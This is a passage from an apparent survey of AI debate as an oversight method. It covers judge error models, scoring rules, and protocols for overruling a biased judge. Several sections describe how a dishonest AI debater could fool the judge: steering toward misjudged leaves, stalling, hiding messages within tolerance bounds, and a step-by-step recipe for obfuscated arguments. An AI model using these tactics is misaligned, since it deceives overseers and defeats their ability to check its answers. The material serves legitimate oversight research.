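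But by Harth's own formula, Bob will point at one of those two, so Alice must be able to explain them. Harth answers that understanding arguments takes only a limited set of skills, because formal proof systems reduce every proof to a few basic operations. This is a good answer for mathematics, where a patient person can check that each line follows from earlier ones without knowing what an eigenvector is. However, somebody still has to check that the symbols mean what the original question meant, which requires understanding the concept. Outside mathematics, the judge usually has no such rules to apply.

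Trained intuition causes a similar problem. A radiologist who has seen tens of thousands of scans may recognise a tumour at a glance without being able to list the steps that led her there, and a judge can't learn this skill during a debate. Alice can still justify the answer differently from how an expert reached it. If a chess player senses that White has a forced win, the debate tree can give a White move for every reply by Black, down to checkmate. For the scan, Alice might say that 930 of the 1,000 most similar past scans showed tumours, and the judge can look up any of these records. But if Bob disputes that one of the old scans resembles the new one in the ways that matter, the judge again needs a radiologist's training to decide.

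Translation may be harder still. Suppose the debaters have learned a language from a vast collection of untranslated texts that no living person can read. Alice says that a certain word means "harvest", because thousands of sentences make sense if it does. The judge can read her translation of any one sentence and agree that it makes sense, but so would many other translations. Her argument depends almost entirely on the claim that these thousands of sentences *together* imply that the word means "harvest", and if the judge is only 80 per cent sure of this, Alice loses. She could try to explain this claim by scoring every possible dictionary on how well it fits the texts. This would turn much of the question into an enormous sum, which is easy to break into checkable steps. But the judge would also have to accept the scoring method, and it is hard to see how to break that down in the same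 way.

None of these cases refutes the hypothesis, because there may be explanations that nobody has thought of but an all-powerful Alice would find. This also makes the hypothesis hard to test on people. Harth was mildly optimistic and put the chance that Ideal Debate works at perhaps 60 per cent, but said this estimate is not testable.

### Debate without factored cognition

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* tries to justify debate from a different premise. Demski starts from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that whenever an outcome badly violates a person's values, there is a way to explain to that person why it does. He extends this to arguments by assuming that every bad argument has a *defeater*, an explanation of what is wrong with it that will convince the judge, and that any bad defeater has a defeater too. One commenter objected that even if someone can describe a flaw in simple terms,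 the judge may not see that the description fits the argument. Demski's premise requires both a simple description and a judge who can see that it fits.

The premise doesn't require every correct answer to have a debate tree. Demski treats debate mainly as a way to protect an easily fooled judge, and he claims less for it than Irving and colleagues did. He expects it to handle problems in something like NP, where the judge can check a whole argument once somebody has pointed out its tricks.

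He also changes the scoring so that the judge assesses each statement as soon as a debater makes it, assuming that nobody will refute it. A debater who seems to refute the previous statement gets 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. Conceding scores 0. The debate may end at random after any turn.

In his example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill she has found, and Alice suggests buying a kitten. Bob objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for her colleagues instead. This convinces the judge, so Bob gets 1 point and Alice loses 2. Alice replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. Alice then gets 1 point, Bob loses 2, and Bob concedes. Both finish on −1, but Bob would have had 0 if he had conceded at the start.

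The 2-point penalty is meant to stop debaters from continuing to argue in the hope of having the last word. Let r be the probability that Alice refutes a false objection before the debate ends. If we ignore later turns, Bob can expect 1 − 2r points from making the objection, which is negative if r is more than one half. If the penalty were only 1 point, he could expect 1 − r, so making a false objection would never lower his expected score.

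Shah replied that the same scoring can protect a liar. Suppose Alice opens with a lie. An honest objection gains Bob 1 point, but he then loses 2 if Alice finds a false reply that convinces the judge. If he thinks she is more likely than not to find one, he does better by conceding. Shah also argued that if every argument, honest or not, has a convincing defeater, no way of scoring the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones.

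Demski accepted this and conceded that he had little argument left for his scoring rule. He still hoped that false defeaters would be harder to find during training than true ones, even if false ones always exist. That may be right for debaters of limited power, but the unlimited debaters in the ideal case would find them all.

Demski's debaters can also avoid answering each other. He imagines Alice proving step by step that 2 + 2 = 4. Bob doesn't attack any of her steps, but says that the answer is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 3 is one more than 2. If anyone questions 2 + 3 = 6, he can say that 2 + 4 is 7, and so on. If the sums were too hard for the judge to check, Bob could continue forever without making a statement that the judge could see was false. Harth's rules prevent this, because Bob can only point at Alice's statements and Alice has to stop eventually. But they also leave Bob no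 way to warn a judge whom Alice is manipulating.

Shah at first believed that Demski's premise implied the weak factored cognition hypothesis, because one could build a tree from the best objection to an answer, the best reply to that objection, and so on. Demski's counterexample was the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If Plato had fish but no evidence of it survives, "fish" is the correct answer, but no argument supports it, so a tree of objections and replies can't support it either. Shah said he had been using "correct" for answers that arguments can justify, and eventually agreed that the premise doesn't seem to imply the hypothesis.

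Plato's lunch is a problem for Harth's version too if "correct" simply means true, because an honest Alice who answers "fish" will lose. Shah suggested aiming for the answer we would want the AI system to give if we knew everything it knows. In the lunch example, that answer would be that nobody can tell from the surviving evidence, and Alice might well be able to defend it. But the definition also covers things the system knows but can't justify to people, and no debate tree exists for those.

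## What an ideal debate needs from its judge

Harth's theorem doesn't rule out the judge accepting a false statement at a leaf. A careful judge will rarely do this, but a perfect liar may be able to win by exploiting those rare mistakes.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are up to a million by repeatedly halving the range, and the judge can correctly tell whether a number is prime for 99.9 per cent of the numbers in it. If the debate ended on a random number, the judge would make a mistake in one debate in a thousand. But the judge is wrong about 1,000 numbers, and an optimal liar can win by steering the debate to any one of them.

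There are 78,498 primes below one million, but Alice claims 78,499. The judge wrongly thinks that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13). Each time Alice splits the range in half, she puts the extra prime in the half that contains 91. Her count for the other half is right, so Bob gains nothing by disputing it. After about 20 rounds, he has traced the error to the claim that 91 is prime, and the judge accepts that claim. Bob may have foreseen this from the start, but he had no better move.

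The opposite mistake helps a dishonest Bob. If the judge thinks that 97 isn't prime, Bob can dispute an honest count and keep choosing the half that contains 97 until Alice has to defend the claim that 97 is prime. So one mistake of each kind is enough to break both soundness and completeness for this question, and even a judge who is right about 99.9999 per cent of the million numbers gets one wrong.

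The liar needs the judge to make more errors if the honest debater has more than one good reply. Suppose a game has 20 moves with two options each, giving about a million possible endings, and a perfect judge would side with Bob at every one. Alice and Bob make ten moves each, so if the real judge gets only one ending wrong, Bob can avoid it. To be sure of winning, Alice needs a misjudged ending for every combination of Bob's moves, which requires at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024, errors in the right places. In the prime debate, one error was enough because Bob had only one sensible reply in each round.

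We should therefore measure a judge by whether a liar can find an error and force the debate towards it, not by the judge's average accuracy. Idealising the debaters makes the judge's errors more harmful, because an all-powerful Alice always knows that the judge is wrong about 91, while a weaker Alice might never discover it.

### A judge who runs out of time

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a judge who reasons well but can only take in a limited number of facts. In their general model, a *debate game*, both debaters see a randomly chosen world. They choose their answers at the same time and then take turns arguing. The judge can run one experiment, such as looking something up, before assigning the reward. The debate's error is the distance between the winning answer and the truth.

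A *feature debate* is a simple game of this kind. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the only move is to reveal the value of one feature. The debaters don't lie about these values, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge starts with the right probabilities and updates them correctly, but ignores that the debaters choose what to reveal. Each debater has N moves and scores higher the closer their answer is to the judge's final estimate.

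The debate reaches the true answer if that answer depends on at most N features, since either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the debate can fail completely.

Suppose a machine runs only if all ten of its switches are on. They are, but the judge thinks each switch has only a 1 per cent chance of being on. With ten moves, Alice shows the judge every switch and wins. With nine moves, she shows nine of them, while Bob uses his moves to reveal irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the casing. The judge then thinks the machine has a 1 per cent chance of running, so Bob wins with the wrong answer, although neither debater made a false statement.

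The judge can also see most of the evidence and still have no idea of the answer. Suppose ten switches control a lamp, and flipping any one of them changes whether the lamp is on. If the judge thinks each switch is equally likely to be up or down, seeing nine of them leaves the judge's probability that the lamp is on at 50 per cent. The best answer for both debaters is then "50 per cent", even though the lamp is either on or off. If the judge instead expects nearly every switch to be down, each one that turns out to be up reverses the judge's confident opinion about the lamp.

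A debater can also stall. Bob reveals an unlikely fault in the machine, and Alice has to use a move to reveal an equally unlikely repair. If each objection takes several moves to answer, Bob can use up all of Alice's moves before she makes her main point.

In the model, debate works better when each fact is independent evidence. Each fact then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, and both debaters simply reveal their strongest facts. A short debate can still give the wrong answer. Suppose the odds start even, Alice has three facts that each multiply the odds in her favour by four, and Bob has ten that each halve them. All the facts together put the odds at 16 to 1 against Alice. With three moves each, the judge arrives at 8 to 1 in her favour, and Bob needs seven moves to reverse this. The judge can at least limit how large the error could be, because if the debaters reveal their strongest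 facts first, none of a debater's remaining facts is stronger than the last one that debater revealed.

Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for bad debates by checking whether the result changes much when the debaters swap speaking order. If it does, the debate is probably far from the truth. But passing this test doesn't show that the debate works. In the example with odds, the order makes no difference, and the wrong side still wins after three moves each.

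### What feature debates leave out

One published objection is that the debaters in a feature debate can't argue about claims. Alice can't make a claim about many features at once, and Bob can't challenge her to defend one part of it. If a polynomial-time judge updates only on the facts in the transcript, the debate can solve only problems in P, whereas the debates in the 2018 theorem can solve any problem in PSPACE.

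Allowing such claims solves the examples above. Alice claims that all ten switches are on, Bob has to name one that is off, and the judge looks at it. For the lamp, Alice says whether the number of raised switches is odd or even in each half of the row, and Bob disputes one half. They split the disputed half in the same way until one switch is left, so a lamp with 1,000 switches takes only about ten rounds. Stalling also becomes less useful, because Alice has to answer only the objection they end up disputing.

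Kovařík agreed that these examples disappear, but he had meant them as simple illustrations of problems that could return in other forms. He expected that any judge and any set of rules would limit how much a debater can explain, and that truths beyond this limit would lose. Debaters would then need a way to convince the judge that a question is too hard to explain, without this becoming a good reply to every question. The paper describes high-level claims as critical to the success of debate.

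The reply seems right, but it makes the negative examples much weaker evidence against debate. They show what happens when the debaters can only present evidence. The remaining difficulty is the one Harth's game has when the debate tree is limited to a fixed number of levels.

### Judges who share a bias

The judge in a feature debate starts with the right probabilities, so only an unlikely world will keep surprising the judge. If the starting probabilities are wrong, the judge's opinion may also swing back and forth in ordinary worlds.

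Random mistakes are easier to deal with. If eleven people are each wrong one time in ten, independently of one another, their majority is wrong only about three times in 10,000. But if all eleven are wrong on the same questions, the majority is still wrong one time in ten.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) proposes a protocol in which Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's claims. In a comment on the paper, Charlie Steiner imagined a biased judge who always finds claims with negative sentiment improbable and claims with positive sentiment probable. For example, the judge might give "the repair failed" a probability of 30 per cent and "the repair worked" 90 per cent. If Bob copies these numbers, they add up to 120 per cent, and Alice can accuse him of inconsistency. If he corrects them, she can accuse him of disagreeing with the judge. Steiner thought that Bob would lose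 either way, because Alice writes the claims and picks which one to pursue.

Irving replied that a bias like this can make the answer unsafe even if people evaluate the whole debate tree instead of relying on debate's shortcut. He was particularly worried about AI systems that do safety research, because people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research has no clear criteria for success, and that human judgment about it is systematically flawed. AI agents could therefore produce research with errors that nobody detects, even if they aren't trying to sabotage it. The paper adds that debate may not solve this problem, because debate doesn't yet have a good way to combine correlated evidence.

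### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for a protocol that still works when the judge has systematic errors in unknown places. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions under some distribution. Bob may then choose a set of questions no larger than this fraction and replace the judge's answers to them with whatever he likes.

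If the debaters have unlimited power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every set Bob could choose. The judge's real mistakes are one of those sets, so an argument that wins only because of those mistakes will fail.

In the prime debate, an ε of 0.1 per cent lets Bob change the judge's verdict on up to 1,000 of the million numbers. If Alice claims there are 78,499 primes, he wins by changing the verdict on the number 91. But he can also beat an honest Alice, who claims 78,498, by changing the verdict on the number 97. She can still defend the claim that there are more than 70,000 primes, because changing 1,000 verdicts can't bring the count down that far. The rule protects the judge from liars, but Alice can no longer win with an exact claim that depends on a single verdict. Chen and colleagues' robust computations exclude the same kind of claim.

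Choosing the distribution of questions on which to measure the judge's errors is harder. Developers could use the questions people normally receive or the questions trained debaters end up asking, and these may be very different. If people are wrong on one ordinary question in a thousand, debaters could learn to ask almost only the questions people get wrong, and the judge would then be wrong nearly every time. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they may not know the natural distribution. In either case, the limit on the judge's errors is still an assumption.

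Even if developers know the natural distribution, Bob still has to specify his set of questions, which is far too large to write down. Irving proposes taking a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. The protocol can ask Cliff whether to reject a question, and it resets him each time so that his answers can't depend on earlier ones. It also tests him on a sample of ordinary questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff has to work out in advance which of the judge's answers might matter anywhere in the tree, which is difficult. It is also unclear how much of this works for debaters with limited power, who can only use sets that they can describe efficiently.

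In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could establish ε by experiment when there are no correct answers to compare the judge's answers with. He also gave a pessimistic analogy in which the judge is an oracle that can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. The oracle's answers about this program and anything relevant to it are a tiny fraction of all its answers, so Bob can reject them all. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

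Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which developers can use to estimate ε. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then reduce it slightly. He admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate that still allows useful progress, but people's actual error rate could be higher.

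### What the judge learns besides the verdict

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even if the judge makes no mistakes and reaches the right verdict, Alice can still use the debate for another purpose. In one of their examples, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. Alice can prove this in many ways, and she selects evidence that also suggests that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Completeness and soundness don't restrict what else the evidence suggests, because the judge only has to decide whether the bridge is unsafe.

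They prove a version of this for the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. Alice claims that a randomised computation outputs "yes" with probability at least two thirds. At each of the computation's T steps, she reports the probability that the next bit is 1, and the protocol draws the bit with that probability. Bob can stop the debate and accuse her of a false report. The judge then estimates the probability from samples. These estimates are never perfect, so the judge has to tolerate small differences between them and Alice's reports.

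Alice can hide a message in this tolerance. To reveal whether a hidden fact is true, she adds a small amount Δ to each report if the fact is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. Holland and colleagues show that if Δ is less than 1/(16d), where d measures how sensitive the computation is to small errors, her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the true probability of a "yes". The information the transcript reveals about the fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until there is nothing more to reveal.

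The channel is slow. In the proof, d is at least 150, so Δ must be below 1/2,400. Δ²T then reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, although the theorem doesn't give the constant needed to turn this into an exact amount of information. The result also assumes that each step is uncertain enough to leave Alice some freedom. It measures how much someone could learn from the transcript, not whether the judge notices the hidden fact or believes something false because of it. The bridge example is about influencing a person, which the theorems don't establish.

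Holland and colleagues address this by letting Bob also object when Alice's reports lean in one direction over the last W steps. This detects shifts as small as about 1/(d√W), so a window of 100 steps catches shifts a tenth the size of those a single step would catch. An honest Alice wins at least 60 per cent of the time when her claim is true, while an Alice who shifts her reports by enough for the check to detect wins less than 1 per cent of the time. The judge has to do more work, and the guarantee covers only this way of hiding a message. If Alice raised her reports on odd steps and lowered them by the same amount on even steps, her average shift would be zero, so this check would seem to miss her.

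### Debaters who have to learn the judge

Most theorems about debate assume that the debaters know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) assumes that they know only a set of possible judges and have to learn from verdicts which one they face. In each round the debaters receive a question, one debater, Alice, proposes an answer, they debate, and the judge gives a verdict, but nobody tells them the true answer.

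In one example, the judge asks the same yes-or-no question every round, and Alice has two arguments. With the good one, the judge gives the right verdict whatever Bob replies, and with the empty one, the judge adopts Bob's answer. Alice doesn't know which argument is which, so she tries combinations of answer and argument until one wins, then keeps using it. If Bob always contradicts her, she finds the right combination after 1.5 losses on average. If he always agrees with her, she has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the empty argument, in which case she wins every round and never switches.

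If Bob wants to minimise his losses in the worst case, he has no reason to contradict Alice. She might always have a good argument and beat him in every round, so every strategy is equally good. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose that Bob minimise *regret*, which here counts only the losses he could have avoided and so gives him a reason to contradict her. The problem seems to lie more in the worst-case objective than in debate, since a Bob who gets a reward for each win would presumably learn to contradict Alice anyway.

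Lechner and colleagues also construct a case where debaters who minimise regret can be wrong in half the rounds, while two cooperative debaters make at most one mistake. They suggest that training cooperative debaters may be promising. However, their cooperative debaters already share the aim of finding the true answer. AI debate is zero-sum because developers can't assume that debaters have this aim.

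Even cooperative debaters can make many more mistakes if the judge is occasionally wrong. In one simple case, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average if every verdict is right, however many rounds they play. If an average of k verdicts are wrong, they can't keep the average number of mistakes below 1.5k. More generally, suppose the best strategy makes at most m mistakes with a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some sets of possible judges, k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to m × k. They also give a strategy that makes at most 16mk mistakes on average.

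For example, a judge who is wrong in 0.1 per cent of a million rounds gives 1,000 wrong verdicts. If d is 20, the debaters might make about 20,000 mistakes, depending on the constant in the theorem. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each prediction, the number of mistakes can stay close to 1,000 when 1,000 of those answers are wrong. The d × k theorem describes a worst case, with judges chosen to make learning hard, and nobody has shown how close the questions people would actually debate are to that case.

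## Obfuscated arguments: when neither debater can find the flaw

Even a judge who never makes a mistake can only rule on the steps that the debaters dispute. If Alice's argument contains an error that Bob can't find, he can't lead the judge to it. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often create arguments of this kind, and that they hadn't found a fix. This is probably the most serious objection to debate, because it applies even when the judge is careful.

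### One flaw in a million steps

An *obfuscated argument* supports a conclusion that both debaters know to be false. A few flawed steps make it invalid, but it is so long that any simple way of exploring it is unlikely to reach one of them. Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so an honest Bob can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Suppose Alice's argument has a million steps, one of which is wrong. The judge can check any step perfectly but has time for only 100. Bob can do no better than pick steps at random, so on average he finds the flaw in one debate out of 10,000. In the rest, every step the judge checks is correct and Alice wins. Training that rewards winning would teach her to argue like this.

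The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments can be long too. Suppose all of Alice's million steps are correct, and a dishonest Bob says that one of them is wrong but he doesn't know which. As before, the judge sees a long argument, 100 correct steps and a debater who insists that there is an error somewhere. The judge must either accept such arguments and give up soundness or reject them and give up completeness. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 protocol, Barnes said she had always thought of this as a completeness problem, since a judge can keep soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

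Checking more steps doesn't help much either. The judge would have to check half a million of them for an even chance of finding the flaw. Barnes and Christiano point out that if developers could check that many, they wouldn't need a complicated debate. Both sides could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human could check every line. That model would also have to be extremely accurate, because if it wrongly rejected one correct step in 1,000, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real flaw.

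### A number that nobody can factor

Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two such primes. A computer can still show quickly that it isn't prime. One test uses the fact that if n is prime, 2ⁿ − 2 is divisible by n. Dividing 2¹⁵ − 2 by 15 leaves a remainder of 6, so 15 can't be prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal that its factors are 3 and 5.

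Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Both debaters know from a primality test that she is lying. She splits the range of possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a million intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, because the smaller of the number's two primes lies in one of the intervals. To refute her, Bob has to say which one. Alice can then split that interval and make him choose again. If Bob could choose correctly every time, he would eventually find the prime, so refuting Alice requires factoring the number. Alice can't factor it either, but she doesn't need to, because she makes the same claim about every interval.

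Bob can present his test together with a proof that it works. Alice can then copy his complaint and say that his proof contains an error she can't locate. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because Bob might be able to convince the judge that an error in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. If so, Alice's failure to find an error is good evidence for his proof, while his failure to find a factor is poor evidence for her claim. In her 2025 comments, Barnes attributed the difference to the debaters' understanding, since they can use mathematical concepts to check quickly whether a step in the proof is correct but have nothing similar for identifying which interval contains a factor.

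An obfuscated argument is therefore dangerous only if the honest debater can't convince the judge that the other side would have found a flaw if there were one. He may not know whether this is true. Or he may know it only from experience, for instance because he has solved hundreds of similar problems and one approach feels messier than another. An intuition like that is hard to defend in a debate.

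### The physics debates

Barnes and colleagues first encountered the problem at OpenAI in 2019, in experiments with human debaters. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. The debaters understood the physics, but the judges did not. Barnes and Christiano later accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

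In the early debates, the two sides exchanged short texts. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate couldn't reliably pick the right answer. The researchers looked for the tricks that led to wrong verdicts and changed the rules to stop debaters from using them.

The most obvious trick was evasion. When an honest debater asked what would happen if an iceberg's density varied, the dishonest one pretended not to understand and changed the subject with a new question. Under the new rules, each debater supported an answer with two to four short claims and could object to the other's claims. The next round was about one disputed claim, and the last round decided the debate.

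A dishonest debater could then make claims that were each true but misleading together, so attacking any one of them was useless. To stop this, the researchers added to each round the question of which answer was better given all the claims, and the honest debater could choose to debate that question instead of a single claim. They also had the judge compare two answers instead of ruling on whether a claim was true, because it is hard to say whether "the King of France is bald" is true or false when France has no king. They used cross-examination to deal with debaters changing the meaning of their words during the debate.

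Another trick was to stall. If chance decided which debater picked the next claim to examine, the dishonest one could keep returning to the same question, so the debate never reached a claim the judge could settle. The researchers therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next claim. Barnes told Filan (2021) that this favours honesty because an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times and win them back by exposing it, whereas a dishonest debater facing a correct argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

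Debates needed a separate rule for judging probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, while the liar says 99.99 per cent. If the judge prefers whoever was closer to the actual outcome, the liar wins 98 times out of 100. The researchers switched to a scoring rule that compares the logarithms of the probabilities the debaters gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule, the liar gains about 0.02 points if the claim is true but loses about 5.3 if it is false, so the liar loses about 0.09 points on average.

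Under the last rule, Bob states each probability on the assumption that Alice's earlier answers are right. This lets him say that two of her claims can't both be true when he doesn't know which is false. He gives the first claim a 50 per cent chance, and the second 0 per cent if the first is true. If he gave each claim 50 per cent without that assumption, he would seem to allow that both might be true.

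These rules work well when the honest debater knows where the mistake is. If he doesn't, he gives up points to choose a claim and has almost no chance of winning them back, just like a dishonest debater challenging a correct argument. The scoring rule still favours him, but only slightly. Suppose one step in a million is wrong. Bob correctly gives each step a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, while Alice gives it a one-in-a-billion chance. Bob then gains about six millionths of a point on average for each step the judge checks. A dishonest Bob would gain just as much against an honest Alice if the judge wrongly rejected one correct step in a million.

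Barnes noticed the problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was convinced that without friction the water would squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, suggested that one pipe would squirt further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. The judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but the researchers wanted debates to end in one small claim that a judge could settle, because comparing two large arguments seemed unlikely to work on subjects the judge doesn't understand.

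### What the argument trees looked like

By late 2020, Barnes and Christiano had written dishonest argument trees for questions about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, the tactic worked for every physics question they had been studying. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in a tree without checking every claim, and at the early branches it was unclear which half contained it. One commenter noticed that in the ball example, the honest debater had assigned the same probabilities as anyone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

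The honest trees looked similar. Two of them contained about 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument expanded. At the leaves, the largest disagreement was about 100 per cent confidence against 96 per cent. A dishonest debater could reach a number like 96 per cent by saying that one of 25 claims is wrong and spreading the doubt evenly. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim about unfamiliar physics to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

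An honest expert who relied on intuition, like the radiologist reading a scan, may have to defend her answer with an argument she didn't use to reach it. So if an argument isn't the debater's real reason for believing the conclusion, that doesn't necessarily mean it is obfuscated.

The trees show that the tactic exists, but not how often it works. Barnes told Filan that the researchers hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" it. They had come up with some of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a debater could get good at making them with practice. She also thought that people might learn to recognise suspicious arguments in a familiar field such as mechanics, but she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like in quantum physics. In 2025, she added that the honest debaters might have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines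 of evidence.

### A recipe for hiding a flaw

Barnes and Christiano also described how a debater can construct such an argument. The debater finds a claim related to the answer they have to defend, one that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it helps the debater defend the answer. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both of these statements in the same way, and so on.

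The method is easiest to follow in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to prove a false statement F. She picks a statement A that is true with probability one half, as far as anyone can tell, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- A implies F.

If both claims were true, F would also be true, so at least one must be false. If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first claim is false. (In logic, a false statement implies every statement.) Nobody knows whether A is true.

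To defend A, Alice picks another uncertain statement, B, and claims that "B implies A" and that "if B implies A, then A is true". Together, these claims prove A. If A is true, both claims are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. She defends "A implies F" in the same way with a third uncertain statement, C. She now has four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every further round doubles the number of claims, so after 20 rounds there are 1,048,576, only one of which is false. Alice can produce any branch of this tree of claims when Bob asks for it, without knowing where the flaw is.

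Constructing an obfuscated argument in a real subject requires a large supply of relevant claims that an expert can't judge either way. In 2025, Barnes wrote that the recipe may well not work for arbitrary claims, given some fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* noted that an obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many leaves. This is easy for prime factors but might often be difficult, and perhaps the debaters could know when it is. The reply was that weaker versions are common. If the task is to find the best example of something, Alice may know that more work would turn up a better answer than hers, but Bob can usually win by working harder to find one. Factoring is unusual because partial progress is almost useless until somebody finds a factor.

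### What limited debaters can establish

Obfuscated arguments aren't a problem for debaters with unlimited computing power, who could just factor the number. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time (the class P), we can trust only conclusions in the class MA.

MA, short for Merlin and Arthur, is the class of questions whose answers have a proof short enough to write out in full and check. Merlin has unlimited computing power but may be lying. He writes one proof of polynomial length, and Arthur, who may use randomness, checks it in polynomial time. If the claim is true, some proof convinces Arthur with probability above two thirds, and if it is false, every proof convinces him with probability below one third. MA is therefore NP with a randomized checker, and it is probably much smaller than PSPACE.

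A commenter suggested that each debater should write out a detailed argument before the debate, so that the other could quote the unsupported parts. The reply was that this works only if the arguments are short enough to write down, which also limits debate to MA. Expanding only the disputed branch, as people had originally hoped, fails if neither debater knows which branch to dispute. Barnes and Christiano described the limit to MA as an analogy with complexity theory and didn't prove that no protocol could do better.

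They thought the problem mattered in practice because experts are often justified in being 90 per cent sure of something even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Trained models may know many things in this way. Barnes gave Filan the example of a rule of thumb that worked throughout a model's training. In theory, the model could defend the rule by stating how well it did on each half of the training data and letting its opponent dispute one half. But an efficient model won't have kept those records, so neither debater could tell which half was wrong.

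Barnes and Christiano allowed two exceptions. A judge can trust an argument if it is small enough for the debaters to find even a single flaw, or if it stays correct unless many steps are wrong. In the second case, random checks are enough, as with the robust computations of Chen and colleagues.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave a formal reply in which the honest debater is limited to polynomial time while the liar has unlimited computing power. They called it *doubly-efficient debate* because it keeps the work small for both the honest debater and the judge.

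Suppose a program has T steps, some of which require a human judgment. The debaters predict these judgments, and Alice writes out the result of every step. Bob runs the program himself and names a step he claims is wrong. The judge checks only that step, which requires at most one human judgment however large T is. Every step passes if Alice is honest, but if her final answer is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from the earlier steps it uses, and Bob can find it by going through the program in order. An honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, only slightly more than running the program takes.

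Unlimited computing power doesn't help Alice lie, because both sides know the program and she has to commit to every step of it. She can't claim in one step that a huge interval contains no factors, since the judge couldn't check that step. The theorem shows that under these conditions, refuting a lie is no harder than telling one, as Irving and colleagues had hoped in 2018.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The program is a plan in ordinary language to search for studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws, and then run the statistics. People have to judge whether a study has a clear flaw, and they may disagree. Suppose Alice discards a study and says that three quarters of people would find it flawed. If Bob disputes this, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who find it flawed is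 close enough to three quarters.

When judgments are uncertain, somebody has to draw each answer at random, using the probability that Alice reports. Alice could cheat if she drew it herself, so each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point. If Alice picks 0.7 and Bob picks 0.6, the final number is 0.3. As long as one of them picks at random, the other can't influence the final number. If Alice said that "yes" had a probability of 0.75, the answer is "yes" whenever the final number is at most 0.75.

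Small errors in these probabilities can also add up. In a program with a million steps, errors of one in a million at each step could change the final answer completely. The theorem therefore assumes that if no judgment's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ, where K is a limit on the program's sensitivity. K is about 1 for a program that asks one question about one randomly chosen study, but it can be about a million for a program that succeeds only if a million judgments are all "yes". With this assumption, an honest debater wins with probability at least three fifths. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also verified a version of this theorem with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

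The judge now needs a number of human judgments proportional to K². For a program with a million steps, this saves nothing once K reaches about 1,000. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published proof require about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The Lean version uses different constants, and a practical protocol would need far fewer answers, but the theorem establishes only how the number of answers grows.

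### The price of writing everything out

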